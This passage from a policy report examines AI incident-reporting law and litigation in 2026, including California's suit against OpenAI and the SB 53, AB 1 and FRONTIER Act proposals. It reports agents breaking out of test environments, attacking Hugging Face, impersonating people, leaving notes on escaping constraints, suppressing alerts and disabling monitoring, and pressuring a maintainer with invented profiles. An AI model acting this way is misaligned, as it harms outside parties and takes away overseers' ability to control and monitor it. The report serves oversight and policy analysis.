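The law's reporting threshold excluded an attack by hundreds of unsupervised agents on an outside company. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all security incidents at AI companies. Some limit is reasonable, since officials would learn little from a report on every blocked login. But a law that requires reports mostly after deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage will leave out near misses that could help officials prevent such harm.

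The deception clause is the exception, but a developer has to settle difficult questions before the clause requires it to report. Arnold and Llerena object that an incident report is supposed to help answer those questions, and the summer's events support their objection. If the Hugging Face case had qualified and the 15 days had run from July 20, OpenAI's report would have been due on August 4, but OpenAI did not publish its findings about tampering until August 26. Anthropic needed almost six weeks to conclude that its first account of its models' behavior was wrong.

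A duty to report any escape from a test environment, whether or not it caused harm, might have produced a warning before the attack. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet without permission around May 26. With a 15-day deadline, a report would have been due around June 10, a month before the agents entered Hugging Face. This assumes that the team would have recognized what it saw as an escape and that Cal OES would have known what to do with the report. Neither is certain, but existing law gave the state no right to a report about what the team saw.

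Voluntary reporting gave the public far more information than the act would have required. Even if the incident had qualified, Cal OES would have received only a brief, confidential report. OpenAI instead published a long technical report and let two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish their own. Anthropic released a transcript of the Mythos 5 attack, so outsiders could check its revised interpretation against what the model had done.

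OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. The published reports therefore cover the agents in much more detail than the people running the tests. Anthropic agreed to give METR broader access, including interviews with staff who could share confidential information.

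Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Later that month, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in development. Wider coverage would not have revealed Anthropic's January and April incidents any sooner if the reporting deadline still ran from discovery, because Anthropic did not search the records until another company's announcement prompted it to.

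## Officials use disclosures in demands and a lawsuit, June to November 2026

OpenAI was already facing a state lawsuit when its agents attacked Hugging Face. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General's Office sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had put speed to market ahead of users' safety, disregarded experts' warnings and falsely assured people that ChatGPT was safe. The suit concerned harm to ChatGPT's users, such as self-harm. After July, officials also turned to the harm that unreleased models could do to outsiders, relying heavily on what OpenAI and Anthropic had published.

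### The letter from 15 attorneys general

Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and 14 other Republican attorneys general wrote to Altman on August 3, 13 days after OpenAI announced its role in the attack. They said OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes.

The attorneys general used OpenAI's words to describe the test, including its statement that the agents had run without the filters that normally stop a model from attempting dangerous hacking. They took the scale of the attack, more than 17,000 actions, from a technical timeline by Hugging Face. Two of the most damaging details came from Reuters, which reported that an agent had left notes explaining how later agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints, and that monitoring systems had become disconnected in some earlier tests. The attorneys general would probably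 have sent OpenAI a letter even if its announcement had been much shorter, but the letter would have been less precise.

The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve 11 categories of material, but did not yet ask it to hand any over. The categories include records of any earlier break-in by an OpenAI model, the agents' notes, and concerns or complaints about safeguards. The attorneys general also told OpenAI to make sure nobody suffered for whistleblowing.

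Finally, they asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", a description taken from the company's announcement. OpenAI could resume the evaluations once it showed that it could run them in a controlled way.

That request could reduce disclosure if it lasted. Developers use tests of this kind to learn whether a model is dangerous at hacking, and OpenAI based its High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex on similar ones. The request would not have affected a rival that had never run such tests. But these tests had harmed another company, so the attorneys general had a better reason to object to them than they would have had to object to the blackmail test.

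The letter went only to OpenAI, although Anthropic had disclosed three intrusions of its own four days earlier.

### House Democrats question Anthropic

Anthropic received its own letter a week later, on August 10, when Greg Casar of Texas and 21 other House Democrats sent the company 17 questions (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A companion letter put 23 questions to OpenAI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. Both companies had until August 24 to respond. Ro Khanna, who signed the letter to Anthropic, had thanked the company at the June 2025 hearing for its thoughtful approach to safety.

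Most of what the members knew about the three intrusions came from Anthropic's July 30 post. They added findings from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had reported that a Claude Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent had invented online profiles to pressure the person overseeing the project.

Some of the questions followed up on a single candid sentence. Anthropic had written that Claude "tried and failed" to get real money during a test, and the members asked how Claude had tried and how close it had come to succeeding. They also asked the company to publish its logs of the incidents and to supply the instructions, scoring incentives and written reasoning from each one.

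In July, Anthropic had classified the incidents as operational failures because the models believed that the internet around them was simulated. Its published evidence for that belief appeared to be the models' own written reasoning. But *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, an earlier Anthropic paper, had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behavior. The members' sharpest question was whether Anthropic had checked the belief in another way, such as by re-running the tests under changed conditions.

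Anthropic withdrew the classification on September 9, partly because of re-runs like those the members had described. It might have done so without the letter, since it said it had rushed its first analysis. The members had found the weakness in the classification by reading two documents Anthropic had published, and a company that published neither would have been harder to question.

They also asked how many times in the past year a model Anthropic used internally had acted outside its authorized environment, and how many of those incidents Anthropic had disclosed to a government, an affected outsider or the public. A similar comparison of incidents and disclosures later became central to California's case against OpenAI.

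The Democrats were in the minority, so they could ask for answers but not compel them. Stanciuc noted that only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could bring about the sworn testimony they wanted from the companies' chief executives.

### The "honor system" and the call for hearings

On July 30, the day Anthropic disclosed its incidents, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for hearings. "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," she wrote, according to CFO Dive. She wanted Congress to hold the hearings when it returned from its summer break and to advance the FRONTIER Act, the incident-reporting bill she sponsored.

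Anthropic had volunteered its incidents, so in one sense the honor system had just worked. But officials could not check whether its list was complete, and the list still omitted the fourth intrusion.

California's Assembly discussed the Hugging Face attack at a hearing on August 10, but Congress moved more slowly. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee in mid-September. Two days later, Rep. Lori Trahan was still pressing House leaders to take up AI (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

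### California's claims against OpenAI

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. On September 30 he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. According to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with California law.

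On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI Group, which develops the models, and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

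The state alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by building highly capable models without safeguards to match and making false statements about their safety. Vinyas (2026) notes in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, that the fraud claim also covers the agents' own conduct, including impersonation and using stolen credentials.

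This part of the claim matters to anyone who writes a system card. A developer might write "our model impersonated an employee to get into a database" to describe a fault in the model. If a court accepts California's theory, that sentence could also help prove that the company engaged in a fraudulent business practice, at least if the database belonged to a real outsider.

The state's other claim is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Bonta alleges that the agents' break-ins obstructed the free use of property and that OpenAI's practices endanger people and businesses with internet-connected devices. In its press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argued that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's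 experiments.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged unfair practices and correct whatever is causing the nuisance. The state also seeks the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, legal fees, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

The size of that penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each of one million misled customers, they would owe $5 billion. A court order that changed how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to the company than a fine near the lower figure.

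### OpenAI's reports as evidence

Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable", partly because OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI had described such signs in August. The state also notes that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps it argue that the company knew the danger.

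Bonta also cited newer reports, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). One was OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Another was research OpenAI published in November, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Any developer could have published this finding about AI models in general, but Bonta used it to support his case against OpenAI because OpenAI had published it.

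This is much stronger evidence of legal risk from disclosure than the commentary on Anthropic's prospectus, which only predicted it. But the state had other sources. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI did, reporters had spoken to people who knew how OpenAI worked, and the attorney general had subpoena power. Without OpenAI's reports, Bonta could probably still have sued over the attack, but he would have found it harder to describe the missed warnings and the later monitoring failures.

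The state also gives OpenAI little credit in the complaint for publishing. It calls the company's statements about the attack "self-serving" and alleges that they encouraged people to imagine rogue machines when the real cause was poor oversight.

### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

The state's most serious allegation about disclosure is that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 times it lost control of its agents during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI recently admitted the higher number to investigators, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

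If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had published about a third of the incidents it knew of. The state alleges that the company also refused to give investigators detailed information about all of them. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta repeated at a press conference that the company had not given details of dozens of incidents, Lecher (2026) reported in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*.

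The gap doesn't by itself prove deception. Some of the unpublished incidents may have been trivial, such as an agent reaching an outside web page and doing nothing there. OpenAI may still have been investigating others, or organizations may have asked it not to identify them, as some asked Anthropic. The omission would also be much less misleading if OpenAI presented the 27 incidents as examples than if it implied they were a full list.

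SB 53, California's transparency law, probably did not require OpenAI to publish the other incidents. A developer reports even the most serious incidents to Cal OES confidentially. Bonta's complaint therefore presses OpenAI to account for incidents that the law may allow it to keep private.

OpenAI itself gave the state the total, so its partial disclosures to investigators also supplied evidence. A developer with poorer records might honestly have given a lower number, making the gap between that number and its public reports look smaller.

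### Why the state used older laws than SB 53

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance provision of the Civil Code, but not SB 53. Vinyas's summary of the claims also lists no violation of SB 53.

One likely reason is that the state would have struggled to show that OpenAI failed to report a critical safety incident. A deputy director of Cal OES had testified in August that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold. OpenAI could have cited this state official's testimony in its defense if Bonta had claimed that the company broke its duty to report the attack.

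California's allegations that OpenAI misled the public and failed to comply with its own policies resemble violations of SB 53's other duties. But those duties cover only statements about catastrophic risk and policies in the company's loosely worded legal framework.

The Unfair Competition Law, an older consumer law, has no such limits. If OpenAI falsely told customers that it monitored its models closely, the state can call the statement deceptive without proving that anyone risked a catastrophe. The state can also rely on promises in a voluntary document, so OpenAI and Anthropic's separation of legal and voluntary frameworks may protect them less than it first appeared to.

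The penalties are a less convincing explanation. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for one violation, 400 times what the older law allows, but gives the state fewer ways to multiply the total penalty or change how a company works.

### OpenAI's reply

In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers have found in their own models. The company's spokesperson said it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misaligned behavior. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to.

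OpenAI has a point about its rivals, since models from Anthropic, Google and Meta had also entered outside systems during tests and Bonta's suit names none of those companies. The reply is weaker against the allegation of deception, because similar incidents at other developers would not make OpenAI's statements about its precautions accurate. The statement Smalley quotes also does not explain the difference between 80 incidents and 27.

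Bonta also had reasons to focus on OpenAI that were unrelated to how much it disclosed. The Hugging Face attack was the most serious known incident that summer. In October 2025, his office had also finished a long investigation of OpenAI's restructuring plans and announced concessions meant to ensure that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Bonta may have taken an apparent failure more seriously because he had negotiated with the company over safety a year earlier.

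### How officials treated the other developers

The letters from the attorneys general and the House Democrats went to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had published the most about their models' intrusions. None went to Meta or Google. Google's incidents became public only in September, so officials had little chance to ask about them in August. The pattern is still consistent with the candor penalty, because legislators have few facts to ask about when a developer discloses little.

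But disclosure does not explain why officials treated OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic, since both had published a great deal. Anthropic received difficult questions from Congress. OpenAI also received difficult questions, along with a demand to stop some of its tests, a subpoena and a lawsuit. Anthropic had found its first three intrusions in its own review, and they were less severe. Officials may have given it credit for finding them, or they may have pursued the worst incident first. Two companies are too few to tell these explanations apart.

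Private plaintiffs distinguished less between companies. In November, four nonprofit groups sought a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same competition law as California's suit. The groups base their argument on the defendants' own warnings, including a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and a passage in Anthropic's share prospectus telling investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups quoted that passage within days of the prospectus's latest amendment.

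The opening of the complaint quotes a milder remark from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns". Meta still became a defendant. A cautious company gives plaintiffs fewer striking quotations, but they may still sue it.

### What the lawsuit does to incentives

The California suit gives developers a reason to publish less, because OpenAI's published reports gave the state evidence. It also gives them a reason to either publish everything or make no claim to openness, because OpenAI's alleged failure to publish the rest let the state call it deceptive.

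Suppose a developer knows of 80 incidents, and each one it publishes costs it $100,000 in bad publicity and legal risk. If it publishes none and investigators discover some, it pays $10 million. If it publishes 27 and investigators discover some of the others, it pays $20 million, because customers and courts conclude that it only pretended to be open. Of these figures, only the dollar amounts are invented.

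| What the developer publishes | Cost of publishing | Expected total, 20% chance of discovery | Expected total, 90% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 incidents | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| 27 incidents | $2.7 million | $6.7 million | $20.7 million |
| None | $0 | $2 million | $9 million |

On these numbers, silence is the cheapest choice until the chance of discovery passes 80 percent, when publishing everything becomes cheaper. Publishing only 27 is never the best choice. A lawsuit that makes partial disclosure more expensive will push developers toward silence unless officials are also likely to find out what developers hide.

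The example assumes that silence brings a smaller penalty than partial disclosure. That may be wrong for a company that says nothing about incidents but assures customers its tests are secure. California alleges that OpenAI's general assurances were misleading, and a developer that had published no incidents could face the same allegation. To avoid it, a silent developer would also have to stop advertising its safety, which would most hurt a company that attracts customers and staff that way.

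A developer that can't publish every detail can avoid looking deceptive by saying how much it left out. It could write, "We have found 80 incidents and describe 27 of them here," and explain how it chose the 27. People would ask about the number, but investigators could not later say the developer had hidden it.

Appearing to keep a secret can do considerable harm to a company's reputation. Vinyas wrote that if OpenAI had really stonewalled the attorney general, it was hard to believe the company's public statements about transparency were in good faith. On this view, an allegation about missing reports can make people trust the published ones less, even accurate ones.

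Eight other states sued OpenAI together on October 14, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on users, and Florida and Texas have their own suits. Vinyas found that the demands in these cases range from requiring disclosure of incidents to halting new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards. A court could give the public more information by ordering OpenAI to disclose every incident, but the order would not bind Anthropic, Google or Meta. OpenAI would have to report its incidents while its rivals could choose whether to report theirs, as under a law that covered only one developer.

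## Proposals to add verification to disclosure, August to December 2026

SB 53 requires large developers to publish reports but does not assign anyone to check them. In November 2025, before the law took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that it "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement would depend on news stories, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

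The next year went much as ARI had expected. A watchdog group made the first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53, basing it on the developer's own system card. California says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents during an investigation that led to a lawsuit under older laws.

ARI also objected that SB 53 sets no minimum for what companies promise. A developer could publish a framework saying, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. An auditor who checked only compliance would pass that developer for following its framework. Someone would also have to judge whether the promises were adequate. Most of the proposals of late 2026 provide for a check on compliance, adequacy or both.

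### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, which it had not supported until Newsom signed it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the company had lobbied against the law.

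OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass an outside party's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

The definition covers the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents downloaded private code, but not the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because Claude didn't break through any security to send it. It also wouldn't cover a model that deceived only its own developer. As both outlets describe the request, the developer would do the monitoring itself, so the state would still depend on what the developer noticed.

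Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company called AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could become a "moat" protecting established developers. If monitoring cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on monitoring, while one just over SB 53's $500 million threshold would spend 4 percent. OpenAI made a similar argument against state rules in 2025, when it told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs and "early-stage teams often cannot".

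Kimura also thought that the protections might be necessary as models became more capable, and saw no contradiction between the two views. Supporters of stricter rules have another reply. When a tougher California bill appeared in December, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *RTFB* that the bill's important restrictions apply only to frontier developers, so it would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This reply is convincing for start-ups that build products with other companies' models, but less so for a company about to train its first frontier model, which would take on the costs just as it began to compete with the leaders.

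Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, found the company's talk of supporting SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea of a model being dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers, and that hearing it from OpenAI helped.

The request came in the last days of the legislative session. On August 31, legislators approved a different bill, SB 813, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). Newsom had signed it and AB 1405 by mid-September, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). SB 813 directs a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and sets a date of January 1, 2028, for this. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by 2029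 and is meant to stop unregistered auditors from selling the audits it covers. California was thus preparing a supply of qualified assessors and auditors, but might not have all of them for two years or more.

### The Carnegie report on carrying out SB 53

In November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to putting SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks what they claim. The title phrase comes from Bommasani and colleagues, whose 2025 report to Newsom shaped the law.

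Ziosi and colleagues write that California's early decisions will affect for years how it manages AI risks. The most important include how detailed frameworks should be and how the state should triage incident information.

An auditor can check a statement only if it is specific enough. If a developer writes, "We run at least 500 deception tests before staff use a new model," an auditor can count the tests. A statement such as "We assess our models appropriately" leaves little to check. Precise promises already carry more legal risk than vague ones, and adding auditors without requiring detail would widen that gap. A state that wants audits therefore has a reason to also set a minimum level of detail.

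Under SB 53's narrow definition, Cal OES may receive so few reports that it hardly needs triage, which means deciding which reports need attention first. A broader definition would make triage necessary. If six developers each reported 80 incidents a year, about the number California attributes to OpenAI, the office would receive 480 reports. If a first review took two working days, those reports would take 960 days, or about four full-time specialists. The specialists would also need to recognize that an odd message board matters more than a blocked login, which OpenAI's own managers missed before the attack on Hugging Face.

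Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California should follow SB 53 with further action. They want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

Several contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, from the writing group, is now at Anthropic; Michael Chen, also from the group, is at Cal OES; and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves and states that the work came first. Cuéllar had also helped lead the California Report, so he was assessing an approach he had helped devise. The ties are to both the companies and the office that receives their reports, so they don't suggest an obvious bias toward either. But they are a reason to seek other opinions on whether the approach itself is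 right, such as ARI's criticism.

### AB 1 and evaluators inside the companies

California lawmakers questioned AI executives at a hearing in October and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had doubted in August whether anyone was complying with SB 53, introduced AB 1 to rewrite that law. Her summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), gives the summer's incidents as the reason. It was unclear whether any of them had met the reporting threshold, so the public knew about them largely because companies had volunteered the information.

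AB 1 would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include that summer's losses of control. Developers would have to report an incident within 24 hours instead of 15 days, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Reports written that quickly will often be wrong, as Anthropic's first account of its intrusions was, so officials would have to treat an early report as a warning and expect a better account later.

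AB 1 would also require developers to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. Under SB 53, a company can avoid awkward findings by promising few tests. AB 1 would make that harder, but a weak assessment could still miss a great deal, so the bill's effect would depend on how closely someone examined the assessments.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts whom the state would assign to work inside the large developers, could learn of problems as they happen. An annual auditor arrives afterward and reads the records the company kept. An evaluator at OpenAI in late May could have heard about the agents' message board from the team that found it, and asked why the tests were continuing. Evaluators would still miss some incidents. Anthropic's January intrusion went unnoticed in its transcripts for months, and an evaluator would have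 found it only by searching them.

AB 1 would also remove a conflict of interest by having the state assign auditors. A company that picks its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

The bill would also cover more developers. According to Mowshowitz, it lowers the computing threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, the European figure. The strictest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever their revenue. They would therefore apply to a start-up that had raised $2 billion but sold nothing, which SB 53 exempts from its full duties.

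Cal OES would gain the power to issue emergency orders, including orders to disclose information about an incident. The state could use these orders during an incident, as an alternative to subpoenas like those it says OpenAI did not fully answer.

Mowshowitz reports that Attorney General Bonta and his department are co-sponsoring AB 1 and that Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author. He also lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcomed the bill in a personal capacity. A companion bill introduced the same day, SB 27, would go further by limiting how much computing power developers devote to AI research. As of December 8, both bills had only just been introduced. Mowshowitz endorsed AB 1 and expected legislators to fix technical problems in it.

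### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the main federal bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill began as one part of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

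The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats SB 53's four kinds of incident, but for two of them it drops the requirement that someone be hurt. Any loss of control of a frontier model or theft of its weights would count. Developers would have 72 hours to report to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly qualify, but the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company might dispute whether smaller escapes count. The deception clause is unchanged, including the exception for tests designed to elicit the behavior.

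The bill has three levels of duty:

- Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model and report incidents.
- A large developer must also publish a framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has followed it. The developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.
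- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years, must also hire a verification organization licensed by the government.

The licensed verifiers would assess at least every six months whether a company's framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models it uses only internally, and say what it should correct. The company would have to publish a redacted version of each assessment. The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks. A developer that promised to do "essentially nothing" could pass a compliance audit today, but under this bill its framework would probably fail the minimum requirements, and a verifier would have to call it inadequate.

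The company would still choose and pay its verifier. To limit the risk this creates, the bill sets rules on conflicts of interest and lets the government revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to be unsafe. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. This should make it easier to find organizations willing to do the work, but it removes one reason for them to be careful.

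The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. At the maximum, a company that hid a required report would owe more than the $5 million fine from the earlier two-developer example by the sixth day, and more than the $30 million fine by the 31st.

By July, the House had referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). It had not become law by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

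### Senate talks, Amodei's plan and the White House accord

Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune began negotiating a separate bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that sources considered it the only bill with a chance before 2027. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote that the government could also block unsafe models.

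A duty of care could give developers more reason to test their models than a pure reporting rule, under which bad results only embarrass them. A developer that had found deception in its model and reduced it would have evidence of reasonable steps, while one that had never looked would have little evidence. The effect would depend on what the secretary accepted as proof. The sources had told Gold that the senators might introduce the bill within a week, but Congress had passed no such law by early December.

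Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. In December, Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", the same charge that OpenAI had faced in August. Under the plan, Anthropic would have to accept evaluators in its own offices, a larger concession than supporting SB 53, which mostly formalized what the company already did.

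The White House has relied on voluntary promises. Under an accord signed with President Trump on September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies have until December 31 to do so. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so they must hire auditors before they know the standards. The accord does include Meta, which has disclosed much less about its models' misbehavior than OpenAI or Anthropic, but a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

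According to LaCasse, more than two dozen advocates asked the administration in September to publish the details of its separate voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, and a nonprofit sued to get them.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Wider duty to report misbehavior | Required testing | Outside check | Developers covered | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request | Yes, for break-ins during development | Monitoring by the developer | None proposed | Developers under SB 53 | SB 53's $1 million maximum |
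| AB 1 | Yes, for losses of control | Risk assessment before internal use and release | Evaluators assigned by the state | More than under SB 53 | Penalties and emergency orders |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for losses of control and stolen weights | As federal minimum rules for frameworks require | Annual auditor, and licensed verifiers for the largest | Frontier developers nationwide, in three levels | $1 million per violation per day |
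| Senate talks | Not among the reported terms | Proof of reasonable precautions on request | Commerce secretary | Not settled in public | Power to block models |
| Amodei's plan | Not among its main terms | Risk assessments and outside testing | Evaluators inside laboratories | Frontier laboratories | Power to block risky training |
| White House accord | No | No | Auditors the companies hire | Six signatories | None in law |

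A level playing field requires comparable tests, coverage of all serious competitors, and a real chance of getting caught. AB 1 and the FRONTIER Act come closest to meeting these conditions. AB 1 is stronger on testing and on the independence of the people who check. The FRONTIER Act would apply one set of definitions nationwide, and its daily fines would make long concealment expensive. Judging by their main provisions, neither bill would make incident reports public, but both would give officials far more to compare. Customers would learn more from the audits and assessments published under the FRONTIER Act, if companies did not redact too much.

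### A national floor or a national ceiling

A federal law could set minimum requirements and let states add to them, or it could preempt (override) state laws that demand more. If Congress copied SB 53 word for word and barred states from adding anything, California's requirements would become the most any state could demand. Illinois would lose its annual audits and New York its 72-hour deadline.

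When its sponsors introduced it, the FRONTIER Act was stricter than any state's law in most respects. But it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. AB 1 deals with all three, and by December it proposed going further than the federal bill, with embedded evaluators and a 24-hour deadline. Had Congress passed the federal bill in the summer, California could not have adopted those measures in the winter.

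The bill lets the under secretary update the rules for frameworks, but not the definition of an incident. The under secretary can also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If more efficient training let a company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover that model. ARI had warned about this in 2025, noting that California's legislature can amend a law in a year, while Congress may need several years even when most people agree on the change.

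Some protection would also disappear. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The federal bill has no such general ban, but it penalizes knowing falsehoods in the report that accompanies a model and false statements in certain filings that larger developers make to the government. There might even be an initial gap, because the ban on state rules has no delayed start date, while developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and the government would have up to 180 days to set up incident reporting. The bill does not specify whether "new" obligations include state laws already in force, so how serious this would be depends on how courts read the term.

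States would keep some powers. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal law. They could still use general laws that don't target AI developers, so California's suit against OpenAI, which rests on consumer and nuisance law, should survive.

One argument for a single national standard is that it would simplify reporting. From January 2027, a developer with one serious incident will have to report it to Cal OES, New York's new office and two agencies in Illinois, on two different deadlines. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CSIS argues that Congress should build on what states have tried, which would also reduce the burden on companies. It observes that the strictest state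 bills failed and that those that passed mostly mirrored what the industry already did. A national standard based on that consensus would be easy to comply with, but might require little beyond existing practice.

One standard would also support the level-playing-field argument, because officials could compare companies directly if every developer counted the same events and reported them to the same office. The totals would become harder to compare if three states amended their definitions separately.

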